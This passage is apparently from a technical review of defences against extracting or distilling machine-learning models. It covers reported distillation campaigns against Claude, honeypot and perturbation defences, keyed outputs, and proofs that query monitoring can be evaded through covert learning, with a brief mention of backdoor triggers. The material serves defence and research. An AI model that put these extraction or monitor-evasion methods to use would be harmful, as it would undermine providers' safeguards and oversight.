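The total comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Resellers provided much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training traces even if the service withholds the real ones. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

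Anthropic said it had built detectors for extraction patterns and coordinated groups of accounts, tightened its checks on some types of accounts, and begun sharing evidence with other companies. It said it was also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but did not describe them.

Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House sent federal agencies a memo making similar accusations, mostly against groups based in China, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memo, the White House promised to share information and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare's commentary found underwhelming.

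Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the number of laboratories distilling Claude at seven and says Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. That campaign involved 151 million exchanges and targeted Claude's chain of thought, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is about nine times the total for the three campaigns Anthropic described in February.

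The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar accusations against DeepSeek in early 2025 drew a rebuttal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that distillation is common in legitimate work, and that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on copyrighted material. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

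### Altering answers only for suspected copyists

The three agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. In principle, this leaves ordinary customers' text unchanged and allows much stronger changes to the text suspected distillers receive. But the agencies also say that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Those checks would catch an obvious change, such as repeating "fiber" down the page.

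*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes Knowledge Trap, a defence that gives suspected attackers true answers of little value. It relies on a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, made up of 1,500 accurate but useless topics in a field such as medicine. One example is the ancient theory of the four humours. The answer on each topic mentions three other topics. Before adding a topic, the researchers checked that training on it barely improved a small test model.

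The defence gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has run. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its normal answer. Many extraction programs choose their next query from names in the previous answer, so they query the honeypot topic, receive an answer that names three more, and continue. In one 200-query test, about 90% of the queries after detection went to the honeypot.

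Dai and Dong measured how often the copy gave the same answers as the original, GPT-4.1, after 500 queries. Average agreement across five tests in medicine, finance and law fell from 44.0% to 37.8%, and on one medical test it fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. None of 8,242 ordinary benchmark questions set off the detector. One part of the score uses the fraction of the copyist's total query budget already used, which a real owner wouldn't know.

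Knowledge Trap makes each query less useful to a copyist, but it doesn't prevent copying. It also doesn't mark the copy, because the planted facts are true and public and a model could have learned them from another source.

The protection also depends on how the copyist works. It almost vanishes against one who sends a fixed list of questions. When the copyist split the 500 queries over 20 sessions, the defence lowered agreement by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the effect might be zero. The honeypot's 1,500 topics can also absorb only about 1,500 queries. In the medical tests, the defence lowered agreement by 11.3 points at 1,000 queries and by 8.1 at 2,000. Dai and Dong expect a larger honeypot to last proportionally longer, but MiniMax's campaign alone ran to over 13 million exchanges.

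Javaheri and colleagues also think the most promising approach is to analyze many related queries together, since a single query rarely reveals a copyist. They believe providers currently use this kind of analysis only to find campaigns after the fact. Even a fast detector would miss copyists who buy records of other people's conversations with a model. ClawBeat lists such purchases among the methods in Anthropic's September report, and Martindale describes them as harder to stop than direct attacks. Those conversations were with ordinary customers, so the service had no reason to alter its answers.

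## What an authorised user can still recover

A perturbation is worthwhile only if authorised users can still get something from the outputs that an outsider can't. This may be possible because the user knows something the outsider doesn't, such as the routing matrix, or because the owner sends the user different outputs. The user may also need less than the outsider does, such as a label instead of an exact probability.

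### Perturbations that cancel for a user who knows R

Suppose an authorised user knows R and the outsider doesn't. The owner adds a perturbation z to the path delays and releases y′ = Rx + z to both of them. The user estimates the link delays by least squares, which means choosing the x̂ whose path totals have the smallest sum of squared differences from the released values. That x̂ satisfies

RᵀRx̂ = Rᵀy′

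where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting Rx + z for y′ gives

RᵀR(x̂ − x) = Rᵀz

If exact readings would determine every link's value, RᵀR is invertible, so the user recovers x exactly if and only if Rᵀz = 0. That is, for each link, the changes to all the paths that use it add up to zero.

Take two links with delays of 2 and 3 ms, and three paths:

| Path | Links used | True delay (ms) | Change | Released |
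|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link 1 | 2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Link 2 | 3 | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Both | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

The changes to paths 1 and 3, which share link 1, add up to zero, as do the changes to paths 2 and 3, which share link 2. Least squares therefore gives the equations 2x̂₁ + x̂₂ = 7 and x̂₁ + 2x̂₂ = 8, so the user still gets 2 ms for link 1 and 3 ms for link 2.

To an outsider, paths 1 and 3 look alike. Even an outsider who knows the owner's rule can't tell which path uses both links, because least squares finds a perturbation that obeys the rule for each possibility:

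| Path that uses both links | Delays of the two links (ms) | Changes to paths 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 2 and 3 | +1.5, +1.5, −1.5 |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | −1.5, +1.5, +1.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 and 2.67 | +0.83, −0.83, +0.83 |

The owner needs redundant paths for this, because if every path is independent of the others, only z = 0 satisfies the condition. The user also loses a way to detect faults, since a mismatch between path 3 and the sum of paths 1 and 2 would normally indicate one.

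The owner also cannot use the same z indefinitely. If link 1 slowed from 2 to 4 ms, the released values for paths 1 and 3 would both rise by 2 ms, and the outsider would learn that those paths share a link. The owner could redraw z whenever the delays change, but if the draws average to zero, the outsider can average them out.

### When the owner can only add delay

An owner who publishes measurements can lower some of them, but one who holds packets back can only increase a path's delay. In the second case, no nonzero perturbation z cancels. Each entry of Rᵀz is the sum of the changes to the paths that use one link, and if none of those changes is negative, the sum is zero only when they are all zero. Since every path uses at least one link, Rᵀz is zero only when z is zero.

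The owner can get around this by adding a constant delay to every path and telling the user what it is. In the example, a constant of 1.5 ms turns the changes into +3, +3 and 0, and the released values become 5, 6 and 5. The user subtracts 1.5 from each and proceeds as before. The constant needn't be secret, since an outsider who subtracts it still faces the same three possibilities. A user who doesn't know it would overestimate each link's delay by 1 ms. The drawback is that packets on paths 1 and 2 arrive 3 ms late.

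### Perturbations that look like slower links

The user cannot detect some perturbations. If z = Ru for some list u of changes to the link delays, the released values are R(x + u), and the user infers x + u with no mismatch. In the example, changes of +1, 0 and +1 give 3, 3 and 6 ms, which fit link delays of 3 and 3 ms perfectly. Every perturbation is the sum of a part like this and a part that cancels out of the estimate. An owner who can only add delay and gives the user no correction therefore always shifts the estimate for at least one link.

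Chiu and He study such perturbations as an attack in *Stealthy DGoS Attack*. Their attacker controls some of a network's links and wants to slow its traffic without getting caught. The network's users run tomography and blame any link whose inferred delay exceeds a threshold. The attacker first chooses the link delays x̂ that the users should infer, keeping those of the compromised links below the threshold, and then adds z = R(x̂ − x) to the path delays.

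In the worked example, every link normally takes 10 ms, the threshold is 150 ms and no link can plausibly take more than 2,000 ms. An attacker who controls all the links can add 2,240 ms in total, while one who controls fewer can add 15,190 ms, because the users will blame the links the attacker doesn't control. In simulations on real network layouts, the attack added between 4 and 30 seconds per path.

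Knowing R does not protect the users here, because the attacker relies on them to use the correct R. An owner's perturbation of the same form would mislead authorised users just as much.

### SecureNT

Du and colleagues' SecureNT system gives trusted users the true routing matrix and the same altered delays that everyone else sees. To alter the delays, it generates a fictitious network, calculates that network's path delays, smooths and rescales them, and adds the result to the real delays. Its stated aims are small changes to the delays, a large error in the layout an outsider infers, and a small error in trusted users' link estimates.

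The smoothing keeps the readings useful but limits the protection, because it makes the delay added to each real path more nearly proportional to its number of links. If the delays were exactly proportional, the effect would be the same as slowing every link by an equal amount. Authorised users could still tell which links were slowest, but outsiders could also still infer the real layout.

The researchers tested SecureNT on four real network layouts with 13 to 21 links each. Each had fewer measured paths than links, so trusted users couldn't have determined every link delay even from exact readings. Their main task was to find congested links, which is easier. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged links that are congested with the share of congested links that the user finds.

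| | Exact readings | SecureNT |
|---|---|---|
| Low congestion, two smaller networks | about 0.87 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Low congestion, two larger networks | about 0.87 | 0.80–0.82 |
| High congestion, all four | 0.75–0.77 | 0.70–0.72 |

At low congestion, the scores fell by 2–8%. (The paper's stated range of 7–10% doesn't match its own figures.) AntiTomo and ProTO lowered them by 12–15%.

Against SecureNT, the trees that outsiders inferred had an average similarity of about 0.79 to the real layout, compared with nearly 1 without a defence. The score stayed steady as the number of probes rose from 200 to 1,800. Hou and colleagues found that a random tree scores 0.6, so an outsider still gets almost halfway from a random guess to a perfect map. This comparison is rough because the 0.6 comes from another paper, which tested other networks. Trees inferred against ProTO scored about 0.6 in its designers'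 tests and 0.825 on SecureNT's two smaller networks.

Trusted users therefore lose little under SecureNT, but outsiders can still recover a lot. SecureNT also works only for users who are allowed to know the layout, since R is what the owner wants to hide.

### Keys for authorised users

A model's customers don't know its weights, so the owner would have to give them some other secret, such as a key that generates the perturbation. Suppose the true logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the key and the input together generate the noise 3, −1 and 4. The service releases 5, 0 and 4. A customer with the key generates the same noise and subtracts it.

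An owner who can recognise authorised customers could send them exact outputs over an encrypted connection. A key is more useful when authorised and unauthorised users receive the same data, such as a published table of measurements.

A few searches found no scheme that lets a model's customers subtract noise this way, though one may exist. The closest is *Safe Distillation Box* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2021), which gives every customer roughly the same labels but gives only those with a key probabilities that are good for training a student model. The key is an image of random noise, which an authorised customer blends in equal parts with each photograph before sending the result to the model. The owner trains the model to classify both blended and plain photographs correctly, but to give misleading probabilities for the plain ones.

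The table shows the students' accuracy on CIFAR-100. The students also trained on the correct labels, so the test measures whether the teacher's probabilities help someone who already has labelled data.

| Student's teacher | Small student | Student with the teacher's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary model | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Protected model, without the key | 60.8% | 75.8% |
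| Protected model, with the key | 73.7% | 79.9% |

The protection nearly disappears if the copyist lowers the temperature, the number by which distillation often divides the logits before the softmax. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 4 in their main CIFAR-10 tests, where a student without the key scored 85.2%. At a temperature of 1, the same student scored 87.20%, compared with 87.25% for the student of an ordinary model. A copyist can choose whichever temperature works best, although Ye and colleagues count these results as evidence of robustness.

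Other keyed schemes also withhold the label. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), the owner trains the model on images transformed with a key. Customers with the key get nearly normal accuracy, but accuracy collapses with a wrong key or an untransformed image. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) also locks the model itself, and describes earlier locks that an attacker with the weights could remove by further training. These schemes are meant to make a stolen model file useless, which is a different problem from preventing someone from copying a model through its answers.

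A key also can't stop its holder from becoming the copyist. *OML* (2024), on distributing models while keeping control over their use, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited authorised queries. It also gives a limit on the number of authorised answers N:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ))/ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error of the copies the owner wants to prevent, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and c is a constant. An owner who wants to prevent copies with an error of 0.1 instead of 0.05 can permit only about a quarter as many answers.

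### Different answers for suspicious accounts

Giving everyone wrong answers at random hurts honest users more than extractors. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a customer who asks once gets a wrong answer 20% of the time, while an extractor who asks the same question 21 times and takes the majority answer is wrong about once in 1,000 cases. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that such errors raise the number of queries an extractor needs by only a logarithmic factor.

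Owners can avoid this by perturbing only the answers to suspicious accounts. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence, D-ADD, that examines each account's most recent 64 or 256 queries together. It groups the queried images by predicted class, then compares the mean and spread of the model's internal representations in each class with those of the training data. If the total difference is too large, the service returns random labels.

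In the main tests, D-ADD lowered the owner's accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points and reduced the accuracy of copies to roughly that of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of a copy trained only on labels from 89.0% to 10.9%, which no defence that leaves the labels unchanged can do.

Mei and colleagues measured the small loss of accuracy on test images that resemble the training data. They also tested the detector with honest customers who sent handwritten digits from a different source. At a setting that accepted 95% of honest queries, so that one in 20 would get a random label, the detector also accepted 8% of the copyist's queries. That share rose to 14% when the honest customers sent only three of the ten digits.

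D-ADD assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than a copyist's do, an assumption MISLEADER's designers rejected. When a copyist mixed 5,000 genuine photographs with unsuitable ones, D-ADD held the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25.9%. When a copyist sent only the genuine photographs, the copy reached 70.8%. Mei and colleagues conclude that mixing isn't worthwhile, but a copyist with enough suitable photographs wouldn't need to mix.

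A provider can also leave every answer intact but require more computation from suspicious customers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that customers solve a puzzle before receiving an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that look more like extraction. This could multiply an extractor's computing effort by up to 100 and an ordinary user's by up to two.

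### Why queries may not reveal an extractor

All these selective methods must recognise an extractor. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines the limits of doing so from queries alone. It calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from recovering the model. The paper's theorem covers models that could be computed by a reasonably small decision tree, which asks a short series of questions about the input. For these models, no efficient defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can also be sound, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

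The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). They ask whether a biologist whose experiments are visible to everyone can learn from the results without letting anyone else do so. In their solution, an efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples.

Suppose the hidden function takes four bits and returns 1 if the first and third bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner wants to send 1000 to find out whether the first bit matters, but that query would reveal her plan. Instead she does the following:

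1. She asks for the answers to some random inputs. Two of them are 0110 and 1101, and both answers are 1.
2. She secretly picks those two and adds them to 1000, bit by bit, writing 1 wherever the total is odd. This gives 0011.
3. She sends 0011, which looks like another random input, and the answer is 1.
4. She adds the three answers. The total, 3, is odd, so the answer to 1000 must be 1 and the first bit matters.

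With only these steps, an observer could work out which inputs she had combined by solving simultaneous equations. So she also flips a few bits at random before sending each query, which makes some of the observer's equations wrong. Solving such a system is called learning parity with noise, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to do it for long inputs. The flips sometimes make an answer wrong, but the learner can combine the results of many queries. For decision trees, she uses them to find small groups of input bits whose parity correlates with the output.

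Like the observer, a defence that monitors queries can't efficiently tell this extractor's queries from those of a customer who sends random inputs. If it accepts that customer, it must also accept the extractor. Canetti and Karchmer conclude that this raises concerns about monitoring as a defence.

*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) stresses that covert learning, which hides the learner's queries, is meaningful only when learning from random examples is computationally hard. A model that is easy to learn from random examples doesn't help the defender either, because an extractor could learn it from ordinary-looking queries without disguising them.

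The theorem doesn't show that monitoring fails for today's image classifiers or language models. The masked queries for decision trees look like random strings of bits, whereas honest customers of these models send photographs and sentences. An owner can also use evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, such as payment details or identity checks. Such checks have limits too, as shown by the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported.

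### Users who need only part of the output

Some changes to the readings mislead a user who needs each link's delay but not one who needs only the total. In the network with two links, changing the readings by +1, −1 and 0 gives 3, 2 and 5 ms. The user then infers link delays of 3 and 2 ms when the true delays are 2 and 3 ms, but the total of 5 ms is still correct.

The same applies to classifiers. Any defence that preserves the top label is harmless to a user who reads only that label. But suppose a customer sorts photographs automatically when the top probability exceeds 0.6 and sends the rest to a person for checking. If the service changes the probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the label stays the same but a person checks the photograph unnecessarily. A change from 0.45 to 0.70 would be worse, because the customer would accept a doubtful answer unchecked.

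The owner can protect such a customer by keeping each probability on the correct side of 0.6, but only if the owner knows the threshold. The more thresholds customers use, the less the owner can change the probabilities.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 photographs a top probability of 0.70, about 700 of them should be labelled correctly. If a defence lowers these probabilities to 0.45 but preserves the labels, about 700 are still correct, so accuracy is unchanged even though the stated confidence is now 25 percentage points too low.

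A customer with some labelled photographs of their own could find that answers marked 0.45 are right 70% of the time and correct for this. That works if the defence changes all such answers in the same way. But if half of the answers marked 0.45 have a true probability of 0.70 and the other half have a true probability of 0.45, they will be right 57.5% of the time. The customer can then correct the average but can't tell which answers are more reliable. A copyist with labelled photographs could make the same correction, so a defence that is easy for customers to undo protects the owner very little.

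A few searches found no study of how much these defences damage calibration, though one may exist. Capping the total change to the probabilities limits the damage, but the cap doesn't show how many decisions the damage affects.

### Outside auditors

People who test a model independently often need more than its labels. Mazeika and colleagues criticised OpenAI for returning only the top 2% of probabilities and AI21 Studio for returning only the top 0.03%. They argued that this limit rules out some honest uses and harms external transparency.

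Suppose a lender's model approves two groups of applicants, with an average probability of 0.90 for one group and 0.60 for the other. A label-preserving defence could release 0.55 for every approval. An auditor with the logits would still see the gap between the groups, but an auditor with only the released probabilities would not, even though the model is much less certain about the second group and a small change in circumstances could lead it to reject many of those applicants.

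Selective defences could also misclassify auditors as copyists. An auditor may send many applications that differ only in age or sex, which does not look like ordinary use. If the service responds with random labels, the audit's results will reflect the defence rather than the model.

The owner could give a verified auditor exact outputs, including logits, but structural extraction works best with logits. The auditor would also examine different outputs from those customers receive, so the results might not describe the service customers use.

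Some audits can work with less information. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) restricts the auditor to cross-group queries and measures how much the answers reveal about which model is being audited. In one example, the auditor starts with 1,000 possible models, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. The audit removes 5.64 bits, leaving about 20 possible models.

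The paper also proves that finding a small set of these queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, and presents this as a barrier to extraction. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and an extractor who can make more queries doesn't need the smallest set. The count of remaining models is a more useful safeguard because the owner can use it to decide when an audit has revealed too much.

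## Whether hiding structure prevents a working copy

Defences built for networks suggest a way to protect models. The owner would perturb a model's outputs until outsiders couldn't determine its structure, while customers still got useful answers. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An outsider learns about the hidden structure only from the outputs.
2. A suitable perturbation leaves many structures consistent with those outputs.
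3. Those structures differ in what the outsider wants.
4. What the authorised user needs doesn't single out the true structure.

If all four hold, the owner can serve the user and keep the secret.

The premise about outputs is not literally true of networks or models, because outsiders bring knowledge of their own. Jagielski and colleagues advise owners to assume that an attacker knows as much about the task as the model's designer. They also cite an attack that recovered a neural network from the power consumption of the chip running it. Such knowledge rules out some of the structures that fit the outputs, but several can remain possible, as when readings of 5, 5 and 5 fitted three different trees. The argument therefore depends mostly on what the outsider wants and what the user needs.

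### Delivering one quantity while hiding another

Here g(s) is what the user needs to know about a structure s, and h(s) is what the outsider wants to know. (Earlier, g(s) stood for the complete outputs, but some users need less.) If the user and the outsider see the same outputs and start with the same knowledge, the outsider can calculate anything the user can. The owner can then deliver g and hide h only if g doesn't determine h, which means that at least two possible structures have the same g but different h.

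A network can meet this condition when a user needs only the total delay to each of the three receivers, because all four possible trees can produce the same three totals. SecureNT also relies on its trusted users already having the routing matrix. They want only the link delays, and a list of delays such as 2 and 3 ms doesn't show an outsider which paths use which links.

In functional extraction, g and h are the same. The customer and the copyist both want accurate answers, so an answer that is useful to the customer is also useful to the copyist. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) calls this a dual-use dilemma, because distillation extracts the same mapping from prompts to responses that customers pay for. Javaheri and colleagues think changes to a language model's responses probably can't prevent distillation, and they also give dual use as the reason.

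### Structure that a copyist doesn't need

A large consistent set can offer little protection, as the symmetries of neural networks show. The digit-reading network described earlier has 128 hidden neurons, which can be ordered in about 10²¹⁵ ways, and each neuron can also be rescaled by any positive factor. All these versions give the same answers, so a copyist who finds any one of them has a perfect copy.

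Much deeper differences between models can also be irrelevant to a copyist. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute a hidden vector and compare it with a vector for each possible answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, a linear transformation turns one model's hidden vectors into the other's. The paper proves that when the probabilities are only almost the same, the two models' hidden vectors can be far from linearly related.

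A small version of their construction has four classes and hidden vectors of two numbers. Each class has a direction, and a photograph's hidden vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct class. The logit for a class is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the hidden vector and that class's direction.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in model 1 | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
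| Directions in model 2 | 0° | 180° | 90° | 270° |
| Logits for a cat, model 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Logits for a cat, model 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "cat" a probability of 0.9999, and the other three probabilities round to zero at four decimal places. But cats and foxes are opposites in model 1, cats and dogs are opposites in model 2, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. If the owner rounds the probabilities to four places, an outsider can't tell which arrangement the model uses, but a copy with either arrangement works equally well.

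Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that some models they trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had very different hidden vectors.

### What accurate answers give a copyist

Suppose the released answers differ from the original model's by at most ε on ordinary inputs, and a substitute reproduces the released answers to within η. The substitute then differs from the original by at most ε + η on those inputs. For example, if the service changes the original's label on 5% of inputs and the substitute disagrees with the service on another 3%, the substitute disagrees with the original on at most 8%. As the copyist reduces η, this bound approaches ε, the error that customers already accept, however well the owner hides the weights.

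*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) compares how accurate the answers are for customers with how accurate the copy is, both measured against the owner's true answers. It describes a defence that makes the two equal. Suppose the owner flips a coin to choose the label for each query in a region containing 20% of inputs, and gives the true label elsewhere. Customers get the right label 90% of the time. The copyist looks for the classifier that best fits the answers, but the true classifier and one that is wrong throughout the region fit equally well. A copyist who picks one of them at random gets a copy that is either 100% or 80% accurate, which averages 90%.

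The copy can also be more accurate than the service. Suppose the owner flips each label with 30% probability, so customers get the right label 70% of the time. The true classifier disagrees with 30% of the released answers. A classifier that differs from it on a fraction d of inputs disagrees with 30% plus 0.4d. With enough queries, the true classifier therefore fits the answers best, and the copyist recovers it exactly if it is among the candidates.

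In one simulation by Xian and colleagues, the copy was 90% accurate, compared with 98% for the service. Most of the copyist's queries had fallen on the same side of the boundary between the two classes. When the researchers optimised the copyist's queries in a test on handwritten digits, the copy did better than the service in almost every case.

### A limited number of queries

The ε argument doesn't show that a copyist can make η small in practice. Xian and colleagues discuss earlier tests of a defence that flips labels at random near the boundary between classes. With 1,000 queries, the copy was correct about 62% of the time and the service about 90%. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both accuracies moved towards 80%.

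The number of queries a copyist needs depends heavily on the data they already have. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labelling all 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 would cost up to $2,400. An attack that uses 20 million artificial images saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. A copyist who already has 3,000 suitable photographs can pay up to $0.80 per query. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated, because the copyist's costs are comparable to the owner's.

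They also describe a way to make unsuitable queries less informative. If a classifier's boundary is a straight line through the origin, a copyist needs to estimate only its slope. The owner can leave the boundary unchanged for ordinary inputs and bend it elsewhere. With one unrelated piece of line on each side of the ordinary region, the copyist has to estimate five numbers, and with two on each side, nine. Customers get the same outputs as before, as long as the owner recognises their inputs as ordinary.

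A copyist who knows which inputs are ordinary can avoid the bends by querying only those. Shafran and colleagues accept that no defence can stop this copyist without worsening customers' answers, as the ε argument implies.

To show that a limit on queries protects a model, an owner would need to compare the cost of making a good copy with the cost of building an equally good model independently. This comparison should give the copyist realistic data. An owner can also make copying require more computation without changing any answers, as *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* proposes.

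### Answers that are easier to read than to learn from

A student model trained on an answer learns to imitate odd phrases that a human reader can ignore, so an owner might find changes that harm training much more than reading. Antidistillation sampling did this at first, but reinforcement learning removed most of the damage to the student at the perturbation strengths that left the teacher usable.

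Jiang tested nine simple defences on a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. The table compares the accuracy of the answers customers would receive with the student's accuracy on the same set of maths problems.

| Change to the answers | Customers' answers | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | about 72% | 69.4% |
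| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | about 60% | 66.6% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | about 68% | 64.4% |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6% | 31.4% |

Only removing the reasoning hurt the student much, and it nearly destroyed the teacher's own accuracy. Even then, the student's score on programming problems rose slightly. With 30% of the answers wrong, the student did better than the service. But the student was already a capable model, and the comparison doesn't include its score before training, so copying may not explain all of the 66.6%. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family.

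*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of answers sent to suspected copyists. The student model's performance dropped clearly only when at least 75% of its training answers had the altered style. At 50% or less, it did about as well as without the defence, so an owner would need a detector that catches most of a copyist's queries. A copyist can also undo much of the protection by using a capable model to rewrite the answers.

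Good evidence for this kind of defence would be a student that stays worse even after the copyist filters and rewrites the answers and then uses reinforcement learning. People would also have to judge the altered answers as useful as the originals. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also argues for testing defences against students that adapt, since a realistic copyist can discard or reweight some of the data.

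### Inputs that nobody asked about

The ε argument covers only ordinary inputs, and a copy may fail on other inputs. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret input called a trigger. One of its examples is a function that returns 1 for a single secret input and 0 for everything else, much like the networks described earlier that output zero almost everywhere. If inputs are 100 bits long, a copy that always returns 0 is wrong on one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

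That error harms a thief only if someone using the copy sends the secret input. It matters much more to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who may be looking for such inputs. Rare inputs can also matter to ordinary customers, for example when a medical model is given a case of an unusual disease.

Average accuracy can't show whether a copy fails in this way. An owner would have to test copies on rare inputs that customers care about, and show that the copyist couldn't have thought to ask about them.

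### Other differences between networks and models

An outsider measuring a network can use only the available endpoints, whereas a model's customer can usually send any input. The model's owner therefore can't stop customers from probing part of the model while still selling them access to it.

Partial success is also more reliably useful to someone copying a model than to someone mapping a network to attack it. A given number of receivers allows a finite number of tree shapes, and an attacker who puts a fork in the wrong place may flood the wrong link. A model's weights vary continuously, and weights that are nearly right usually give answers that are nearly right.

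People copying a model also tend to start with more than people attacking a network, who rarely have an almost complete map of it. Jiang's student model was a public model that could already solve many of the problems. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, access to data like the owner's affected the quality of the copy more than the method of choosing queries did.

### Functions that are identifiable but hard to learn

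Unlike a customer, who wants answers to particular questions, someone copying a model must be able to predict its answers to new questions from the answers already collected. Identifiability alone doesn't guarantee this, because those answers may determine a function that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

Christiano and colleagues use a theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth on how many examples are enough, in principle, to predict the answers of a yes-or-no function. The VC dimension d of a family of such functions is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every combination of answers. After m − 1 random examples, some method can predict the next answer with an error rate of at most d/m. If d is 100, then 9,999 examples are enough for an error rate of 1%. But the method takes exponential time.

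Anyone with the key to AES, a widely used encryption standard, can compute its output quickly, and usually only one 128-bit key fits a few given pairs of inputs and outputs. But *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn to predict the outputs without the key. The key's owner could therefore sell many outputs without enabling customers to produce new ones.

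Small errors can create a similar gap between the data needed to identify a structure and the computation needed to find it, as they do for anyone observing a covert learner's queries. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a light controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k always changes the light. If 10 of 1,000 switches matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10. Around 85 random settings with correct results are usually enough to rule out all but one. If a fixed fraction of the results are wrong, the number of settings needed still grows like k log n, but researchers believe that the computation grows like nᶜᵏ for some constant c.

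This difficulty depends on the settings being random. A copyist who can choose them can flip one switch at a time and see whether the light changes, then repeat the test with different settings and take the majority result to correct for errors.

Some neural networks are also hard to learn. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves this for networks with two hidden layers, even when the answers are exact. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for one hidden layer when the answers contain very small random errors, so in theory a tiny perturbation could be enough to block learning. Both proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions and random inputs, and they show only that some networks in each family are hard to learn.

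Learnability is also the deciding condition in research on copy protection. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) examines whether quantum physics could let customers run a program without being able to duplicate it. This is impossible if someone can efficiently learn the program's function by querying it. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) credits Aaronson, Liu and Zhang with a scheme that works for functions even a quantum computer can't learn efficiently, provided everyone has access to an idealised black box.

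The owner of a trained model is in a weaker position than the owner of an encryption key. If the owner trained a classifier on labelled examples, the task can be learned from examples, and a copyist who gets nearly correct labels for similar inputs can use the same training method. The owner may have had far more data or computing power than the copyist. That makes copying more expensive, but it doesn't make the task hard to learn in the way that AES is.
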